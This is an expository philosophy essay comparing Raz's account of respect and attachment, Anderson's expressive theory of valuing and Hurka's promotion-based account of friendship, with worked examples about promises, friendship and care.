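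The distinction also helps Raz explain how people can live in very different ways without any of them being mistaken about value. Neither a monk who keeps silence nor a woman who spends all year preparing for carnival can live both lives, and each may find the other's life unappealing. Harcourt points out that on Raz's view such ways of life compete for people's engagement. Since everyone must respect a genuine value but need not engage with it, the monk's indifference to carnival gives neither of them a reason to doubt that the other's way of life has value.

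### What attachments add

Respect can't give a person's life meaning. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) observes that being a teacher or a doctor can help to make a life meaningful, but being a non-murderer can't. A meaningful life requires attachments, his word for the ties to people, causes and pursuits that people embrace as worthwhile.

The first chapter of *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001) explains attachments through *The Little Prince*, Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's story of a boy who believes that his rose is the only one in the world. He cries when he finds a garden full of roses just like her, but later learns that his own rose matters to him because he has watered her, sheltered her and listened to her complaints. Raz concludes that a common history gives a thing personal meaning, but only if the thing was worth caring about to begin with. He adds that listing the world's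 museums and sublime music would not cheer up a suicidal person, because none of the valuable things around him has meaning for him.

Attachments also bring duties. I can choose whether to have children or friends, but once I have them I may be required to favour them. This affects how Scanlon's main example fits into Raz's scheme. Nadia keeps quiet about Tom losing his job. A waiter who overheard the story would also have some reason to be discreet, out of the respect that anyone would owe Tom, but Nadia has further duties to him as his friend. Loyalty to a friend is a response to value other than promotion, but for Raz it comes mainly from an attachment rather than from respect.

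Respect limits such favouritism. Paulo may spend his savings on publishing his aunt's novel even when better novels are still unpublished, but he may not burn a rival's manuscript to improve the chances of his aunt's novel.

Raz returned to attachments in an essay in his last collection, *The Roots of Normativity*. Dorsey's review of the book discusses the essay's main example, in which Abby is friends with Betty, and a friendship with Carol would be just as valuable. Raz thinks Abby shouldn't swap because Betty is unique for her, perhaps having nursed her through pneumonia. He adds that Abby could reasonably mourn the friendship even if an equally good one replaced it. Dorsey agrees about the mourning but doubts that Raz can justify it, since someone who steps on a chocolate bar and is given another just as good has nothing to mourn.

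The comparison with a chocolate bar isn't quite fair, because people don't have a history with a chocolate bar. But Dorsey is right that Raz needs to explain why Abby's history with Betty matters. If Abby's reasons come from the value of their relationship, and a new relationship would be equally valuable, that history must give her reasons in some way that weighing the two relationships' value leaves out.

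### Respecting people

People respect a great surgeon, and stop respecting her if they learn that she faked her results. *Respect* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that we may also come to believe that all people are worthy of respect at some level. Raz's duty of respect for people is of this second kind and rests on the claim that people are valuable in themselves.

Raz argues that being alive isn't good for people, or at least not in itself. It is a precondition of anything good or bad happening to them, much as a ticket gets me into a concert hall whether the orchestra plays well or badly. The value of staying alive therefore can't ground the duty not to kill people. Raz (2001), in *Respecting people*, adds that the objects of respect are people and not their lives.

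Raz holds that the duty to respect people doesn't vary in scope or strength with the value of what their lives contain. Suppose a nurse has two patients. Marta is a cellist with three children and a full diary. Viktor has lost his job, no longer speaks to his brother and spends most days watching television. If the duty depended on how good their lives were, the nurse would owe Marta more respect than Viktor, and would owe Viktor even less whenever he became lonelier. Raz allows that we may not owe the same respect to the lives of murderers, but even then the duty wouldn't change each time a life went better or worse.

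The three stages apply to Viktor much as they did to the novel. The nurse acknowledges his value by talking to him instead of talking about him as if he weren't there. She doesn't kill him or let him die through neglect. She could also become his friend, but she doesn't have to. What counts as acknowledging him depends partly on where they live, since calling an older patient by his first name is rude only in some places. Raz thinks the duty of respect is universal, but that social practices like these give it its concrete forms.

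To explain why people have this value, Raz classes them as valuers, beings who can appreciate and respect what is valuable, and says that this ability is what is special about them as valuers. The value can't depend on how much a person exercises the ability, or Viktor would have less value than Marta. If the value depends on having the ability, someone in an irreversible coma is a hard case. One could say that we still owe him respect as the person he has been, but then that respect isn't grounded in his present abilities.

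### The debt to Kant

Raz describes his views as Kantian in origin, which may surprise readers who think Kant derived morality from the form of rational willing and not from anything's value. Kalderon (2006), in *Respecting Value*, argues that Raz's views and Kant's have more in common than even Raz suspects, and takes up three questions that Raz raises about Kant.

If an end is a state of affairs that someone intentionally brings about, it is hard to see how people could be ends. The teleological view creates much the same puzzle about the value of people. Viktor isn't a state of affairs, and the nurse doesn't bring him about by treating him well. Kant replies in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a rational being is an end that already exists, and one we must never act against. This is very close to Raz's second stage.

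Raz also asks whether the proper object of respect is the moral law or people as ends in themselves, and he chooses people. Kant gives some support to both answers. A footnote in the *Groundwork* supports the first, since it says that respect for a person is really respect for the law that the person exemplifies.

His remaining question is why Kant describes a feeling of respect in moral thought but nothing like it in theoretical reasoning. One might expect a mathematician who grasps a proof to feel the authority of reason as much as someone who grasps a duty. Raz has less need of a special feeling, because his first stage covers any thought about a valuable thing, moral or not. He also applies respect far more widely than Kant, who says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that respect is only for persons and never for things. Kant would therefore not have said that Elena owed respect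 to a manuscript.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green criticised Raz's account of respect in the journal *Ethics* in 2010, and Raz replied in the same issue with *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010). Raz calls the way values provide reasons one of the most basic parts of his view, and says they do this in two ways. We have reasons to engage with value, and we also have to respect it, which means respecting "what has value for the value it has".

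If Elena kept the manuscript only because a collector had offered her money for it, she would be preserving it, but not for its value as a novel. The definition also allows Raz to use one word for our duties to novels and to people without treating them alike, since what respect requires depends on the value in question. It less clearly supports his claim that failing to respect what is valuable is always wrong. A child who kicks over an abandoned sandcastle destroys something with a little value, but it seems too strong to call this wrong.

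### The best action and the most good

Raz rejects promotion without separating reasons from value. He accepts that people have reason to do something only if the act, or something it leads to, is good in some respect. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, puts Raz's view roughly like this: a person has a reason to do something if and because doing it has value, and it is possible for her to do it for that reason. The second condition is there because an act can have value that nobody could act on. Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?*, gives the example of a surprise party in my honour. It might be very good for me to go, but I can't go for the reason that it is my surprise party, because if I knew that, it wouldn't be a surprise.

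This much is compatible with Moore's view. Raz rejects the further thesis that promoting value is the only thing anyone has reason to do. He agrees that one should always take the best action available, but denies that this must be the action that produces the most good, because there may be nothing for the actions to produce more or less of. Suppose I can spend the evening at a good performance of Janáček's opera *Jenůfa*, reading a new book by the philosopher Gerry Cohen or at a dance party. Each is worth doing for its own sake. Raz grants that one may be better than the others, but he does not think it would be better because it maximises anything.

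Moore could answer that each evening adds its own value to the world, so the best evening is also the one that adds most. But I would have to work out which evening was best before I could say which added most, so the total wouldn't help me choose. The example shows that "do what is best" and "produce as much good as possible" are different instructions, though it doesn't refute the promotion thesis.

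Raz thinks maximising makes sense for some goods, such as income, which is a means to other goods, and educational opportunities, which are a condition of having them. He also finds it hard to deny that numbers count when several people are involved. If I can give a benefit to one person or the same benefit to two, I should give it to the two. Raz doesn't discuss these cases further in the book, and they are where promotion looks most plausible. But one can agree that two benefits are better than one without agreeing that Maria should break her promise so that five other people keep theirs.

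Raz also doubts that reasons add up in the way a maximiser needs. Suppose Owen's mother makes him promise never to murder anyone. Murder was already wrong and illegal. If reasons simply added up, Owen would now have more reason not to murder his neighbour than before, which seems absurd. A defender of promotion might reply that the reason against murder was already as strong as a reason can be. But without further assumptions, this would make the reason not to kill one person as strong as the reason not to kill a million, which a promoter would not want.

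Raz's most surprising argument is about well-being, which many people think is the thing most obviously worth promoting. Scanlon thinks the fact that a holiday would be good for me can be a reason for my friends to help me go. But according to Dorsey, Raz denies that the fact that something would make a person better off is a reason for anyone to do it, even a parent acting for a child. Raz thinks well-being consists in success in valuable projects and relationships, so the reasons come from the projects and relationships themselves. On this view, a beekeeper should check her hives because the bees need it, and the fact that her life will go better if she does gives her no further reason.

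Dorsey objects to Raz's account of well-being with the example of two men, Roger and Wilco, who both fail at everything they set out to do. Roger takes comfort in telling his troubles to a barkeeper he hardly knows. Wilco has nobody to talk to and is miserable. Roger's life is surely going better. Dorsey concludes that we have reason, for Wilco's sake, to encourage him to find someone to talk to. This seems right, and it shows that Raz's account is too narrow. But Raz's case against promotion doesn't need that account, since the evening at the opera and Owen's promise don't depend on it.

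Kiesewetter raises a problem for a claim that Raz shares with promoters, that all reasons for action come from the value of the act. In an example he borrows from Jonathan Dancy, a father promises his children that if they do their homework without fuss, he will tie his right shoelaces before his left ones on alternate days. It doesn't matter in what order anyone ties his shoelaces, but once the father has promised, he has a reason to keep his promise.

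Raz could say that the promise makes the act valuable, because keeping promises is good. Kiesewetter argues that this value can't explain the obligation to keep the promise. Preserving trust can't be what makes keeping a promise good, because a man whom nobody trusts can still make a binding promise. According to Kiesewetter, the only thing that makes every kept promise good, and that is true only of kept promises, is that keeping the promise fulfils the obligation it created. The obligation therefore has to exist before the act has this value.

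This is a serious objection to the view as Heuer states it. Raz may be able to answer it, since Kiesewetter notes that Raz seems in other works to explain some reasons indirectly, by the value of something other than the act itself, such as a rule. Promoters would need a similar answer, so the shoelace example doesn't support their view over Raz's.

### Does value need someone to appreciate it?

If Elena gives the manuscript to a library and nobody ever takes it off the shelf, nobody has benefited from the novel, even though everyone has respected it. Raz holds that the novel's value is then unfulfilled, like that of a good fruit that nobody eats or a painting that nobody will see. The novel still has value, but that value has no point unless someone can appreciate it. In this sense, he thinks, values depend on valuers. Part of his argument is that a thing's value has no effect on the world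 until somebody recognises it. For example, a beautiful waterfall can wear away rock without anyone seeing it, but its beauty has no effect until someone notices it.

This might seem to give us a reason to promote value after all. If a novel without readers is unfulfilled, and all value would be pointless in a world without valuers, perhaps we have reason to create valuers so that good things don't go to waste.

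Raz's own remarks suggest that we don't have reason to create new valuers, at least not for their own sake. He imagines a wonderful friendship with someone called John that will never come about. Raz or John might be worse off for having no friends, but the friendship isn't missing anything, because it doesn't exist. "Nothing is unfulfilled simply because something of value could exist and does not," he writes. The same holds for possible people, so a reader who is never born isn't unfulfilled.

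But the novel exists, and so do waterfalls. Raz allows that the beauty of natural things doesn't depend on any social practice, so it seems that waterfalls were beautiful, and their beauty unfulfilled, long before anyone could see them. Suppose the last people on Earth are deciding whether to have children, and the libraries are full of books. The value of these existing things will go unfulfilled unless someone creates more valuers, and the remark about John doesn't settle what the last people have reason to do.

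Raz can still deny that they must have children for the sake of the books. The claim that value has no point without valuers doesn't imply that anyone must create valuers. A lock is pointless without a key, but that doesn't oblige anyone to make one. Raz also notes that calling something a waste suggests that someone has behaved badly, and that a good can go unrealised without anyone having done so. And reasons to engage with value are optional even for people who already exist. Elena does nothing wrong by leaving the novel unread, so it would be odd if she had a duty to produce a child who would read it.

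She may still have some reason to have a child. If she were going to have one anyway, the thought of all the books the child might enjoy could be part of why she looks forward to it. On Raz's account, that would help to make her choice intelligible, just as Paulo's love of sagas helps to make his reading intelligible. But this reason wouldn't make it wrong for her to remain childless. Once born, the child would be owed respect as a person, even if she didn't enjoy those books.

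## How does Anderson connect valuing something with acting rationally?

Raz divides responses to value into those that everyone owes and those that are optional, while Elizabeth Anderson divides them by kind. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* she argues that to value something is to care about it, and that love, respect, admiration and use are different ways of caring. She holds that we act rationally when our conduct adequately expresses the ways we have reason to care.

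Anderson combines a theory of value with a theory of action. She calls the first a rational attitude theory. As Piper (1996) explains in *Making Sense of Value*, it holds that a thing is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it, and that to value a thing for its own sake is to have a complex of favourable attitudes towards it. In one of Anderson's examples, the cosiness of a bedroom makes sense of my feeling snug when I go to bed there. Her theory resembles Scanlon's account, since both explain value through the responses people have reason to give. But Scanlon's account can leave open how admiring a thing differs from loving it, while much of Anderson's theory is about such differences.

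### Love, respect, admiration and use

Anderson calls these ways of caring modes of valuing, and each has its own standards for what a person notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who love their children are proud when the children do well and frightened when they are in danger. Piper points out that if a father felt proud of his children but only regretted that they were in danger, we couldn't properly say that he valued them. Admiration involves different responses. If I admire a chess champion, I follow her games and study her openings, but I don't worry when she has a cold.

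Anderson concludes that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. A father who admired his children the way people admire a chess champion would not come closer to loving them by admiring them more.

Use is the mode of valuing that suits tools and most of what we buy. Someone who uses a stapler makes it serve his purposes and will swap it for another that works as well. There is nothing wrong with this unless the thing calls for love or respect. DuFord's summary of *Value in Ethics and Economics* lists the disputes about markets to which Anderson applies the theory, including commercial surrogate motherhood, the privatisation of public services and cost-benefit analysis in environmental protection. In commercial surrogacy, a couple pays a woman to bear a child and hand it over. Anderson objects that the contract requires the woman to suppress any parental love she comes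 to feel, as though it were an obstacle to delivery. A defender of surrogacy could reply that a couple can pay a surrogate and still respect her, as patients do with their surgeons. But this defender would be accepting Anderson's view that the question is whether the payment is compatible with the right kind of regard.

### From attitudes to actions

In 2000, Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes restated her theory of action in *Expressive Theories of Law*. They start from the value of people, though they add that animals and ecosystems might be fundamentally valuable too. In their view, it is for people's sake that we should do most of the things morality asks of us. To ask how people are valuable is then to ask how we should care about them.

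Caring about a person, like any attitude towards her, is a set of dispositions to notice things about her, to have certain emotions, and to deliberate and act in certain ways. A mother who sees her toddler poke a key into an electrical socket is alarmed, and in her alarm she sees the danger as an urgent reason to act. A father who never treated his daughter's interests as reasons to help her would not love her.

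On Anderson's account, a person expresses an attitude in action by acting on the reasons the attitude gives. An expressive norm is therefore a rule about reasons, with the basic form "take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A". For instance, norms of parental love require parents to take their children's needs as reasons for looking after them.

Anderson and Pildes adapt an example from Christine Korsgaard to show what such norms add. Compare three decisions:

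- I avoid visiting my mother in hospital, so as not to give her my contagious illness.
- I avoid visiting my mother in hospital, to spare myself unpleasantness.
- I avoid watching television, to spare myself unpleasantness.

Staying away is callous only in the second case, where I treat my own discomfort as a justification for avoiding my mother when she is ill. Staying away isn't wrong in itself, since I also do it in the first case. Nor is wanting to spare myself unpleasantness, or it would be wrong to turn off the television for that reason. To see why only the second case is callous, we have to look at the connection between the act and its goal, not just at the results or a list of forbidden acts.

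This may seem to assess my character without settling what I should do, and Anderson and Pildes partly agree. They note that even if it is wrong to act callously towards my mother, it doesn't follow that I ought to visit her, because I might be contagious. They also allow that an expressive norm, stated more fully, would let me take a goal as a reason for an act only if the act has no unintended consequences that ought to weigh decisively against it. With that addition, the norms do guide action, though they are no longer only about goals.

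The last step explains why outcomes matter. It would be absurd to claim to love someone while ignoring how one's actions affect her, and Anderson and Pildes say that we express favourable attitudes largely by pursuing consequences that are good for people. But we ought to care about these consequences because we ought to care about the people. If people weren't worth caring about, we would have no reason to attend to their interests. A consequence is one of a person's interests if it would arouse the rational concern of anyone who cared about her.

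### The ugly bracelet

Anderson relies on the same order of explanation when she claims that most states of affairs have only extrinsic value. One of her examples is an ugly bracelet. Suppose Ingrid cherishes it because her friend Ruth gave it to her. If the two became enemies, Anderson says, it would make sense for Ingrid to stop cherishing it. The bracelet would not have changed, but Ingrid's reason for cherishing it depended on Ruth.

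The bracelet's value is extrinsic, meaning it makes sense to value it only because it makes sense to value something else. It isn't instrumental value, because Ingrid doesn't use the bracelet to get anything. Langton (2007), discussing Korsgaard, explains why the two are easy to confuse. One distinction is whether we value something as an end or as a means, and another is whether its value comes from itself or from elsewhere. Ingrid can cherish the bracelet for its own sake even though its value comes from elsewhere.

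According to Anderson, most states of affairs resemble the bracelet in that we value them because we value something else. When Ruth recovers from an operation, Ingrid is delighted because she cares about Ruth. It would be very odd if she cared about Ruth because Ruth featured in a valuable recovery, or if she treasured the recovery while being indifferent to Ruth. We value people with love and respect, paintings with admiring contemplation and pets with affection, and we value states of affairs mostly because they involve these people, paintings and pets. Anderson thinks the teleological view mistakenly reverses this order of explanation.

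Tucker defends Moore's order in *From an Axiological Standpoint*. He argues that a thing can have value as an end only if it can be a goal, and that only states of affairs can be goals. I can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but Lucy herself can't be my goal. Anderson can accept all this. When Ingrid drives Ruth to a check-up, her goal is that Ruth gets there, and she has that goal for Ruth's sake. Tucker considers a reading of this kind, on which having final value means being the ultimate source of other things' value, and thinks it the best of the three he examines.

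Tucker has another argument that applies to this reading. If Charlie is valuable because he is kind and diligent, we must attribute the value either to Charlie or to the state of affairs of his having these virtues, since attributing it to both would count it twice. Tucker prefers the state of affairs because it contains everything needed to explain the value. Applied to Ingrid, this would mean that the bearer of value is her having a bracelet from someone who is still her friend. But counting a value twice is a mistake only if one means to add values up, and Anderson does not. Also, if Ingrid dropped the bracelet in a park, she would search the grass for it, which suggests that she cherishes the bracelet itself.

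Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Anderson on the order of explanation. They argue in *A Distinction in Value* that such states of affairs derive whatever value they have from the things involved. They suspect that philosophers try to reduce the value of things to the value of states mainly because they wrongly assume that the right response to value must be to prefer or promote it. Tucker allows that if particular things have ultimate value, they may call for love, respect or care, while states of affairs call for promotion.

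### The case against consequentialism

Anderson uses the extrinsic value of states of affairs to argue against consequentialism. If states of affairs matter mostly because people do, then Moore has told us to maximise something whose value is derivative.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because there can be good reason to promote something that has only extrinsic value. Ingrid values Ruth's recovery only because she cares about Ruth, but this still gives her good reason to help Ruth recover. And a consequentialist doesn't have to claim that only states of affairs have value. He can agree that people matter first and add that the way to care about them is to make things go as well as possible for them. So Anderson also needs a claim about what caring for people involves. The hospital example and the differences between love, admiration and use are better evidence against the consequentialist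 than the claim about extrinsic value, because they suggest that someone might produce good results for people and still fail to care about them in the right way.

Anderson also argues that if goods are not commensurable, it doesn't make sense to maximise their values. If Ingrid's love for Ruth and her admiration for a pianist can't be measured on the same scale, she can't calculate whether an evening with Ruth or an evening at a recital contains more value. This counts against a single total for everything good, but a promoter could respond by maximising each kind of good separately. Maria, who could keep her own promise or get five other promises kept, was comparing promises with promises, so incommensurability doesn't help her.

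The past is more of a problem for the promoter. For Anderson, the reasons a person has today depend essentially on her past actions. Ingrid has a reason to keep the bracelet because Ruth gave it to her, and she would still have that reason even if a jeweller could make her a prettier bracelet tomorrow. Takada finds the same backward-looking reasons in Scanlon's account of friendship. For Anderson they aren't limited to friendship, because expressing an attitude towards someone usually means continuing something that has already begun.

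### Valuing as a social practice

On Scanlon's account of value, a castaway who has never met another person can respond to the value of the stars by admiring them, provided their features give her reason to. According to Raz, social practices can shape how people show respect, but not whether they owe it.

Anderson goes further than Scanlon or Raz in holding that a mode of valuing is open to me only if my society has norms for it. Her example is honour. To honour a retiring teacher, I have to do something that people would recognise as honouring him, such as applauding or giving a speech. If there were no established way of honouring people, I could think highly of him but I couldn't honour him.

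Because the norms are public, what an action expresses doesn't depend only on what the agent means by it. Anderson and Pildes describe teenagers who sound their car horn late at night to call a friend. They don't mean to insult the neighbours, but the noise is inconsiderate because they haven't treated the neighbours' sleep as a reason to be quiet. Similarly, a book reviewer may be contemptuous of a novelist without knowing it, because she can't imagine him capable of sophistication and keeps reading his sentences as if he were simple-minded.

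Piper agrees with Anderson about honour but thinks it is an unrepresentative example. Honouring someone is a public performance, like promising, whereas appreciating or admiring someone need not be. She objects most to Anderson's statement in the 1993 book that our responses must "express and thereby communicate one's regard for the object's importance." Piper argues that if valuing requires this, nobody can value a thing secretly or inarticulately.

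She illustrates the objection with a flower company's television advertisement. A man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a small jewel box. She opens it, apparently expecting a ring, and finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it. Perhaps he meant that he was a clown giving himself to her, or that they shouldn't become too solemn. Whatever he meant, he failed to convey it, but it would be very harsh to conclude that he doesn't love her.

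Anderson's best reply comes from the 2000 article, which separates expression from communication. A person expresses a state of mind by manifesting it in what she does, and she communicates it only if she also intends others to recognise it by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, though she does not want to communicate it. Anderson and Pildes also mention a bumbling lover whose awkwardness drives away the person he loves. They treat this as love expressed badly, and the man with the clown pin is in the same position as the lover.

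This answers the example but changes the theory. Anderson and Pildes complain that John Broome, in his review of the 1993 book, mistook a theory about expression for one about communication. The words Piper quotes suggest that Broome had some reason to read it that way.

Anderson also requires that norms for an attitude exist before anyone can have it. She says that if a society lacks norms for expressing attitudes that its members endorse on reflection, the rational thing is to invent some. Piper replies that these people must then already have the attitudes, so conforming to the norms can't be a condition of having them. This seems logically decisive against the strict requirement, but not against a weaker one. People rarely invent a way of expressing love or gratitude from nothing, and even the man with the pin relied on the candles, the restaurant and the jewel box. Anderson could say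 that such complex attitudes develop within social practices, and that people who have them can then revise the practices. This would still distinguish her from Scanlon, though less sharply.

### What it takes to make sense

*Anderson on Reason and Value* by Nicholas Sturgeon, which appeared with Piper's paper and Anderson's reply to both in a 1996 issue of *Ethics*, questions Anderson's account of how reason and value are related. Sturgeon is a moral realist, best known for arguing that moral facts are natural facts that can help to explain what people do. We might say that it makes sense to admire a brave act because the act is good. Anderson's theory seems to reverse this explanation, so that the act is good because it makes sense to admire it. A realist will want to know why it makes sense to admire the act, if not because it is good.

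Anderson can answer much as Scanlon does, by pointing to the act's other features, such as the risk someone took to save a child. She is also better placed than Scanlon to deal with the demon who threatens to hurt people unless they admire him. For Anderson, an attitude consists partly of norms that determine its proper objects. The demon's threat gives me an excellent reason to look impressed, but it isn't the sort of consideration that counts under the norms for admiration. The realist can then ask why we should accept these norms. Anderson answers by appealing to a process in which people justify their attitudes to one another, rather than to a further fact about goodness.

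Anderson sets out conditions for this process to be objective. The participants admit that their actual attitudes may not be rational. They treat one another as having equal authority to make criticisms and proposals, and they exclude no one who is competent to take part. They apply reasons consistently and aim for agreement, starting from reasons they all accept. They also have ways of introducing new reasons and criticising old ones. An attitude makes sense if people would endorse it from the common point of view they would reach through such a discussion.

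Piper notices that "making sense" has two meanings in the book. Sometimes making sense of an attitude means finding an explanation that lets other people understand it. Elsewhere, saying that an attitude makes sense means that the balance of reasons supports it, which is a much stronger claim.

Piper imagines a man who is an outsider in three communities, the one he grew up in and the two between which he now divides his life. All three have rejected and punished him, and he understands each better than any of its members do. He has come to value solitude, silence and activities that bring him face to face with death. He sees the facts that his neighbours would count against such a life as reasons in its favour. He sees no way of making them understand and declines to join the discussion. She argues that his values are still rational, because he can explain them by his experiences and cite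 them as reasons for what he does, and because the values and experiences cohere.

Anderson's formula allows her to agree. A thing is valuable if it makes sense for *someone* to value it, and sociable people can accept that solitude makes sense for a man with that history. Readers of Piper's paper find this easy to accept, which suggests that he could explain himself to people more patient than his neighbours. Anderson's test concerns what people would endorse if they reasoned well together, so the neighbours' failure to understand him now doesn't settle the matter. Piper thinks such a test is unnecessary. But a man brought up among bigots might meet Piper's own conditions, since he might explain his contempt for another race by his upbringing, cite that contempt as a reason for his behaviour and hold it quite coherently. Piper grants that rational values may be morally unacceptable. Anderson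 wants a theory that can criticise the man's attitude itself, so she has reason to keep her test.

### Racist norms

A 1995 review in *Hypatia*, also titled *Value in Ethics and Economics*, argues that the discussion won't rule out racism as neatly as Anderson sometimes implies.

A racist society can pass Anderson's test by its own standards if the participants use their existing norms to decide who is competent to take part. She might expect such a society to fail because a white landowner who refuses to hear his Black tenants' objections breaks the rule about equal authority, and one who lets them speak but then ignores them isn't aiming for a point of view that everyone could share. But the landowner may say that his tenants aren't competent to take part, and someone has to decide who is competent before the discussion can begin. If Anderson insists that the tenants must take part, she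 has assumed the equality that the landowner denies.

Anderson and Pildes offer a way to meet the objection, though they were writing about law. They say that an expressive theory describes the form that constraints on action take, and is not an independent moral philosophy with its own list of what is wrong. The content has to come from substantive values, such as equal citizenship. On this view, refuting the landowner requires a separate argument that his tenants are his equals. The expressive theory then explains how his conduct wrongs them. Courts can take equal citizenship from a constitution, but in ethics no document settles the matter, so Anderson needs an argument for equality from outside her theory of expression.

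According to the *Hypatia* review, the theory's failure to exclude racism is also an advantage, because it lets the theory account for racism's complexity. The examples in *Expressive Theories of Law* show how this might work. If lawmakers denied Black people the vote only to please white constituents, the law would express contempt even if the lawmakers felt none. So would segregating public facilities and giving less money to the ones for Black people, even if no official ever described anyone as inferior. A theory that located racism only in people's beliefs or feelings would miss both cases. Good intentions don't always determine what a state expresses, either. Anderson and Pildes imagine a well-meaning state that puts up signs at public toilets saying that Jews are welcome, and they ask whether the signs would express welcome or an embarrassed unease.

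### Caring about a person and expressing that one cares

If rational action expresses our attitudes, someone who acts this way might seem more interested in her own attitudes than in other people. Promoters suspect something similar of Maria when she keeps her own promise.

Anderson and Pildes reply that expressing an attitude is not the agent's goal. They compare expressive norms to rules of grammar. Someone who speaks grammatically isn't trying to increase the number of grammatical sentences. She has something to say, and the rules govern how she says it. Similarly, a benevolent person aims to help others, not to satisfy her own wish to be benevolent. If I visited my mother in order to have expressed my love, I would be acting for the wrong reason and so fail by the theory's own standard.

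A harder case tests whether this reply is enough. Karl's mother has advanced dementia. He could pay a cheerful actor to visit her on Sundays, and she would take the actor for her son and enjoy the visits just as much. Most of us would think less of Karl if he sent the actor so that he could play golf, but if he had flu, sending the actor might be the loving thing to do. An expressive norm explains the difference, since it specifies which reasons for staying away Karl should accept. But suppose he is healthy and goes himself. If his only reason for going is that sending an actor would express the wrong attitude, he is thinking about himself after all.

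Karl needs an answer that is about his mother. He might say that she is his mother and he wants to spend the afternoon with her, which is different from wanting her to have a pleasant afternoon. Anderson can accept this answer, because on her theory Karl values his mother directly and values her pleasant afternoons because they are hers. Someone who thinks that only his mother's experience matters will say that the actor would have done just as well.

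## Can a view on which value is only to be promoted explain the same cases?

A promoter can count Karl's love for his mother as a good in its own right, in addition to the pleasant afternoon a visit brings, and can hold that this love matters more from Karl's point of view than from anyone else's. In *Value and Friendship*, Hurka builds an account along these lines to answer Scanlon's claim that friendship calls for loyalty before it calls for more friendships.

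### Friendship as a response to other goods

Hurka begins with Moore, who thought that friendship consists in admiring another person's good qualities, and that loving something good is itself a further good. Moore recognised hardly any admirable quality in a friend except an appreciation of beauty, so Hurka keeps the structure of Moore's account but includes more goods. On this view, a friend wants, works for and enjoys everything good in the other person's life, including her happiness, knowledge and achievements, and minds everything bad in it. Hurka calls friendship a higher-level good because it consists of appropriate attitudes to prior goods and evils. People who merely find each other funny may therefore not be friends, even if they spend every evening together.

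Those underlying goods have agent-relative value. Tom's happiness matters more from Nadia's point of view than a stranger's does. Hurka explains this by their shared history. They have done good to each other or to other people, and perhaps been through bad times together. He can't appeal to their friendship, because that is what he is trying to explain. Two people who read about each other in the newspaper and came to care deeply about each other's welfare still wouldn't be friends, since they would have no such history.

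Hurka also holds that an attitude always has less value than its object. Moore had said this about compassion, arguing that a world in which one person suffers and another pities him is worse than a world with neither the suffering nor the pity. Likewise, a torturer's delight is bad, but less bad than his victim's pain, and anyone who could stop only one of them should stop the pain. The simplest explanation, Hurka suggests, is that the value of an attitude is a fixed fraction, such as one quarter, of the value of its object.

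### Nadia's dinner in numbers

Nadia could make a dull dinner lively, and start some friendships among the guests, by telling them how Tom lost his job. Suppose this would reduce Tom's happiness by ten units, and that his happiness counts triple for her because of their history. For simplicity, one person's concern for another counts as one friendship. These figures are illustrative, except for Hurka's ratio of one quarter.

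| Good | Value from Nadia's point of view |
|---|---|
| Tom's happiness | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Nadia's friendship for Tom | 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 |
| A similar friendship between two guests | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

If Nadia betrays Tom, she loses his happiness and the friendship, which together are worth 37.5. Fifteen new friendships among the guests would exactly make up for this loss. With sixteen or more, betrayal produces more value, and she should tell the story unless some independent constraint forbids it.

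The number of new friendships needed to make up for the loss depends a good deal on what one counts. Hurka adds that a person's own attitudes may have extra value for her just because they are hers, as we think people should feel more shame at their own cruelty than regret at someone else's. If this doubled the value of Nadia's friendship, it would take eighteen new friendships to make up for losing it. But new friendships usually make people happier. If each one also brought a guest ten units of happiness, it would be worth 12.5, and three would be enough.

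Scanlon's remark about betrayal may also cover dropping one friend for the sake of others. If Nadia let the friendship lapse and Tom stayed just as happy, she would lose only 7.5, and four new friendships among the guests would outweigh that loss.

Hurka accepts that the priority of existing friends isn't absolute, and Scanlon doesn't say that it is. With that qualification, Hurka's account captures much of what Scanlon says. A person who cares about friendship in proportion to its value will give most of her attention to the friends she has, and will care even more about their happiness than about the friendship. Hurka's example is Sydney Carton in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. Carton gives up any future love for her to secure her happiness, and on Hurka's account he is right to prefer the greater good.

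Now suppose Tom has moved abroad and will never hear about the dinner. His happiness won't change, so the thirty units drop out of the sum, and very little value counts against telling the story. Telling it still seems a betrayal. Hurka can agree, because a teleologist about value may accept constraints on other grounds. He allows that it may be worse to lie to or cheat a friend than a stranger, and he counts a special reluctance to do so among the attitudes that make up friendship.

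That gives the right verdict but not Scanlon's explanation of it, since the value at stake is now a reason to tell the story, and Nadia must keep quiet in spite of it. Hurka also thinks the history matters because it makes Tom's happiness weigh more in her deliberations, while Scanlon thinks it matters because it gives her a reason to keep this particular secret.

### Can friendship settle the question?

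Hurka considers the objection that he has separated a friend's reasons from the value of friendship. He replies that a good friend doesn't derive her reasons from that value. If she sees you in pain, she wants to relieve it. She would be a worse friend if her main motive were the thought that friendship is valuable and this is what friends do. Hurka calls such a motive self-indulgent.

This is true of friends, but it probably doesn't count against Scanlon's view. Because he holds a buck-passing account of value, he can say that Nadia's reason for keeping quiet is that Tom trusted her, and she can act on that reason without thinking about friendship.

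Hurka doesn't claim to have vindicated the teleological view, which he says "may well be false". He describes a possible objection involving friendships between strangers, none of whom has special weight for the person deciding. It may be wrong to destroy one such friendship to create several others, and the value of friendship may be what makes it wrong. He also finds it an attractive idea that constraints rest on respect for values. If knowledge is good, we have some reason to spread it and a stronger reason not to destroy it by lying. Similarly, if free choice is good, we have some reason to give people more options and a stronger reason not to take options away by coercing them. This would explain why it is worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, since a friend's knowledge matters more to us.

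He denies only that friendship could show which view is correct. If friendship consists of the right attitudes to other things, we need to know what those things call for before we can say what friendship involves. Someone who thinks we should only promote a person's good will describe a friend as someone who promotes it, while someone who thinks we should also respect it will add that a friend respects it.

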